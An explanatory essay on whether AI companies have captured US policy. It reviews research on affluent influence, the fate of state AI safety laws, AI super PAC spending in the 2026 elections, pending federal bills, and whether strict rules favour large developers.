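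In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page came close to concluding that American politicians ignore most voters. If that were true, companies would not need to capture much. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups.

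The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. After Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

However, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of both income groups agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent majority got its way 53% of the time and the middle-income majority 47%. People on middle incomes therefore got what they wanted quite often, though Gilens and Page could reply that this was partly a coincidence. People who get a good policy only because richer people also want it benefit from it without having influenced it.

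The political scientist Peter Enns has since challenged the statistics behind the idea that policy ignores ordinary people, and Gelman (2026) discusses the challenge with him in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*. Enns objects that Gilens's earlier research looked only at policies on which income groups disagreed. A reader of the post gave an example of how this can mislead. Suppose lawmakers give rich and poor people equal weight, so that a proposal's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support. If 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich favour one proposal, and the figures are reversed for another, both have a 50% chance. Anyone who studied only these two would conclude that the views of the poor made no difference. Their influence shows only if the study also includes proposals that both groups like or both dislike.

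In the same example, the rich would also seem to have no influence, so the problem alone does not explain why Gilens found that their views mattered. Enns also finds that proposals are more likely to become law when affluent people support them more than others do. Gelman thinks this is close to what most people took from the original research, but Enns doubts that it is an advantage for the affluent.

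Neither side's data can show how much influence AI billionaires have, because "affluent" in these studies means roughly the top fifth or tenth of earners. The surveys also cover only proposals already under discussion, so they don't measure any influence over which proposals politicians consider.

### Six disputes over AI law

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz mostly resisted strict state AI rules, while Anthropic supported some of them.

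| Measure | What companies asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Most wanted it stopped, and Anthropic wanted it narrowed | Legislators narrowed it, then the governor vetoed it |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI and investors wanted federal rules to override state ones, and Anthropic opposed the ban | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI wanted credit for following federal or European rules, and Anthropic endorsed the bill | Became law without compulsory audits |
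| Executive order, December 2025 | An end to differing state rules | Federal pressure on states, but no state law repealed |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Industry groups wanted a veto or a weaker text | Became law with much smaller fines |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Technology companies had resisted compulsory audits in earlier bills | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic persuaded legislators to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

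Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. California taxes those companies and their staff, so it has a reason to listen to them. But some AI researchers and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, and Newsom's objection was reasonable. The public evidence shows heavy lobbying, but not that it caused the veto.

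Newsom has since moved towards the ideas he rejected. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a report Newsom commissioned, which proposes requiring developers to prove they can shut their models down and having state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest ones. His shift makes it more plausible that the veto went against the public interest, but it isn't evidence of who was responsible for the veto.

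The companies' clearest defeat came in Congress. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and child-safety campaigners objected to the ban, and the Senate removed it on 1 July. Most voters had probably never heard of the ban, but the state officials had a strong reason to resist it because it threatened their own powers.

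Supporters of the ban failed again when they tried to add it to a defence bill later that year. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws officials considered too burdensome.

This order is the best candidate for capture in the dispute. Congress had twice declined to block state laws, so if the public interest is measured by what elected representatives repeatedly decide, the order moved policy away from it. The order also gave companies part of what they had asked for. One of its main promoters was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a campaign group, include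 executives at his firm.

These ties are a good reason to investigate, but they do not prove that companies caused the order. The administration said that 50 sets of state rules would slow America in its competition with China, and officials may simply have believed it. The order achieved little at first. California's SB 53 still took effect the following month, and Illinois passed a stricter law within eight months.

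### What the state laws lost on the way

SB 53, also by Wiener, requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, because the law lets the state accept some federal reporting rules in place of its own.

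If audits serve the public and lobbying removed them, their removal was weak capture, since the law is still better than no law. But after the earlier veto, Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and he might have given up the audits for that reason even if no company had complained.

New York's RAISE Act gives firmer evidence, because the legislature had already passed a stricter text in June 2025. That version banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. Their 2026 amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the law covers,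 a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

The law therefore became more favourable to the industry after elected representatives had approved it, and the industry had pushed for the change. Whether this fully meets Carpenter and Moss's standard depends on why Hochul insisted on the change. She may have given in to the companies or wanted New York's rules to match California's. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since New York gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident and created a new office to oversee them.

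Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that defeats a requirement in one state may still face it in another, which helps explain why the industry wants a single federal law.

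These laws give ordinary people information but not much else. Only the attorney general can enforce the safety rules in California and New York, so a resident who thinks a developer has broken them can complain but cannot sue under the law. Kornbluh wants Congress to let citizens sue, as American environmental laws do.

### The 2026 elections

Most of the AI money went to super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that these super PACs spent $72.3 million on the elections. Industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of $79 million across 68 seats.

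| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president and his wife | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it chose, but won in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million, and some of its staff | Binding rules for leading developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
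| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Defeat of candidates close to the industry | All 11 of their targets lost |

The largest funder on the side of stricter rules was therefore also an AI company, Anthropic. Citizens who wanted those rules benefited from its money but had no control over how long the company would keep paying.

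The most expensive contest was a June primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat did not give the industry a more sympathetic legislator.

Such spending can still affect politicians who are not its targets. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how the cryptocurrency industry built a reputation for deciding elections. The industry's main network spread its spending across races that its preferred candidates were almost certain to win, then advertised a success rate above 90%. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that these groups get much of their power in Congress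 from politicians' fear of them. If so, a company could influence a politician's vote without spending anything on that politician's race, and researchers would find this influence very hard to prove.

Voters also had trouble seeing what the money was for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that AI super PACs ran one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's "MAGA" movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

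The November results do not rule out that money affects elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Public First's record split along party lines, which suggests that the swing to the Democrats mattered more than AI spending.

Local votes on data centres give better evidence about AI itself. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, as Stigler's theory predicts when people can vote directly on one question. Data centres are also easier to notice than a clause about audits, because neighbours can see the buildings and worry about their electricity bills.

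### The proposals in Congress

In July 2026 the industry seemed close to getting the single federal law it wanted. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

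The Senate was no quicker. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, and on 29 September AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Companies that preferred voluntary promises benefited from the delay, but that does not show they caused it, because Congress often fails to pass bills that nobody has paid to stop.

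*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- A revised FRONTIER Act from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.
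- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so the industry has lost its main demand for now. But none has become law, and companies may still win that override through amendments. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, though it is the one proposal with a Republican sponsor. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026), who openly favours strict rules, expected a strong bill to pass early in 2027, partly because the elections had made politicians less afraid of industry money. That bill would still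 need Trump's signature.

A good law can also fail if officials apply it badly. Kornbluh reports that the federal centre that tests AI has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the government's oversight of drugs. A regulator that small would have to rely on the companies' own experts to understand their models, so the companies could influence it without bribes or threats. Kornbluh suggests giving a new agency its own source of funding and writing deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them.

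Regulators who are protected from companies can still be pressured by the president. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. A president could therefore replace a regulator for treating a favoured company too strictly, or a critic such as Anthropic too leniently.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

Strict rules could also help the companies they seem to restrain. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, gives two examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford government-required trials much more easily than small ones can. The banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis were so expensive to follow that many smaller banks closed or merged. Both sets of rules may still have been worth having.

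Whether AI rules protect large companies from competition depends on how lawmakers write them. The California and New York laws impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up can compete without paying to comply. Requiring a licence for every advanced model would be closer to the control of entry that Stigler expected industries to seek. Greenblatt wants independent suppliers to retrain existing models for individual users, and licensing could be a particular problem for them. If each retrained version needed its own approval, people might have to get their personal AI representatives from the few companies that could afford the process.

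Leading the Future uses this argument against regulation, although the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, is among its biggest donors. Anthropic supports stricter rules and could afford them far more easily than a start-up could. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic alleging capture would have to show not only that Anthropic might benefit, but also that it sought the rules to keep competitors out and that the public was worse off as a result. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against such a motive because the law spares small developers most of its duties, but its position on a licensing law without that exemption would be a better test.
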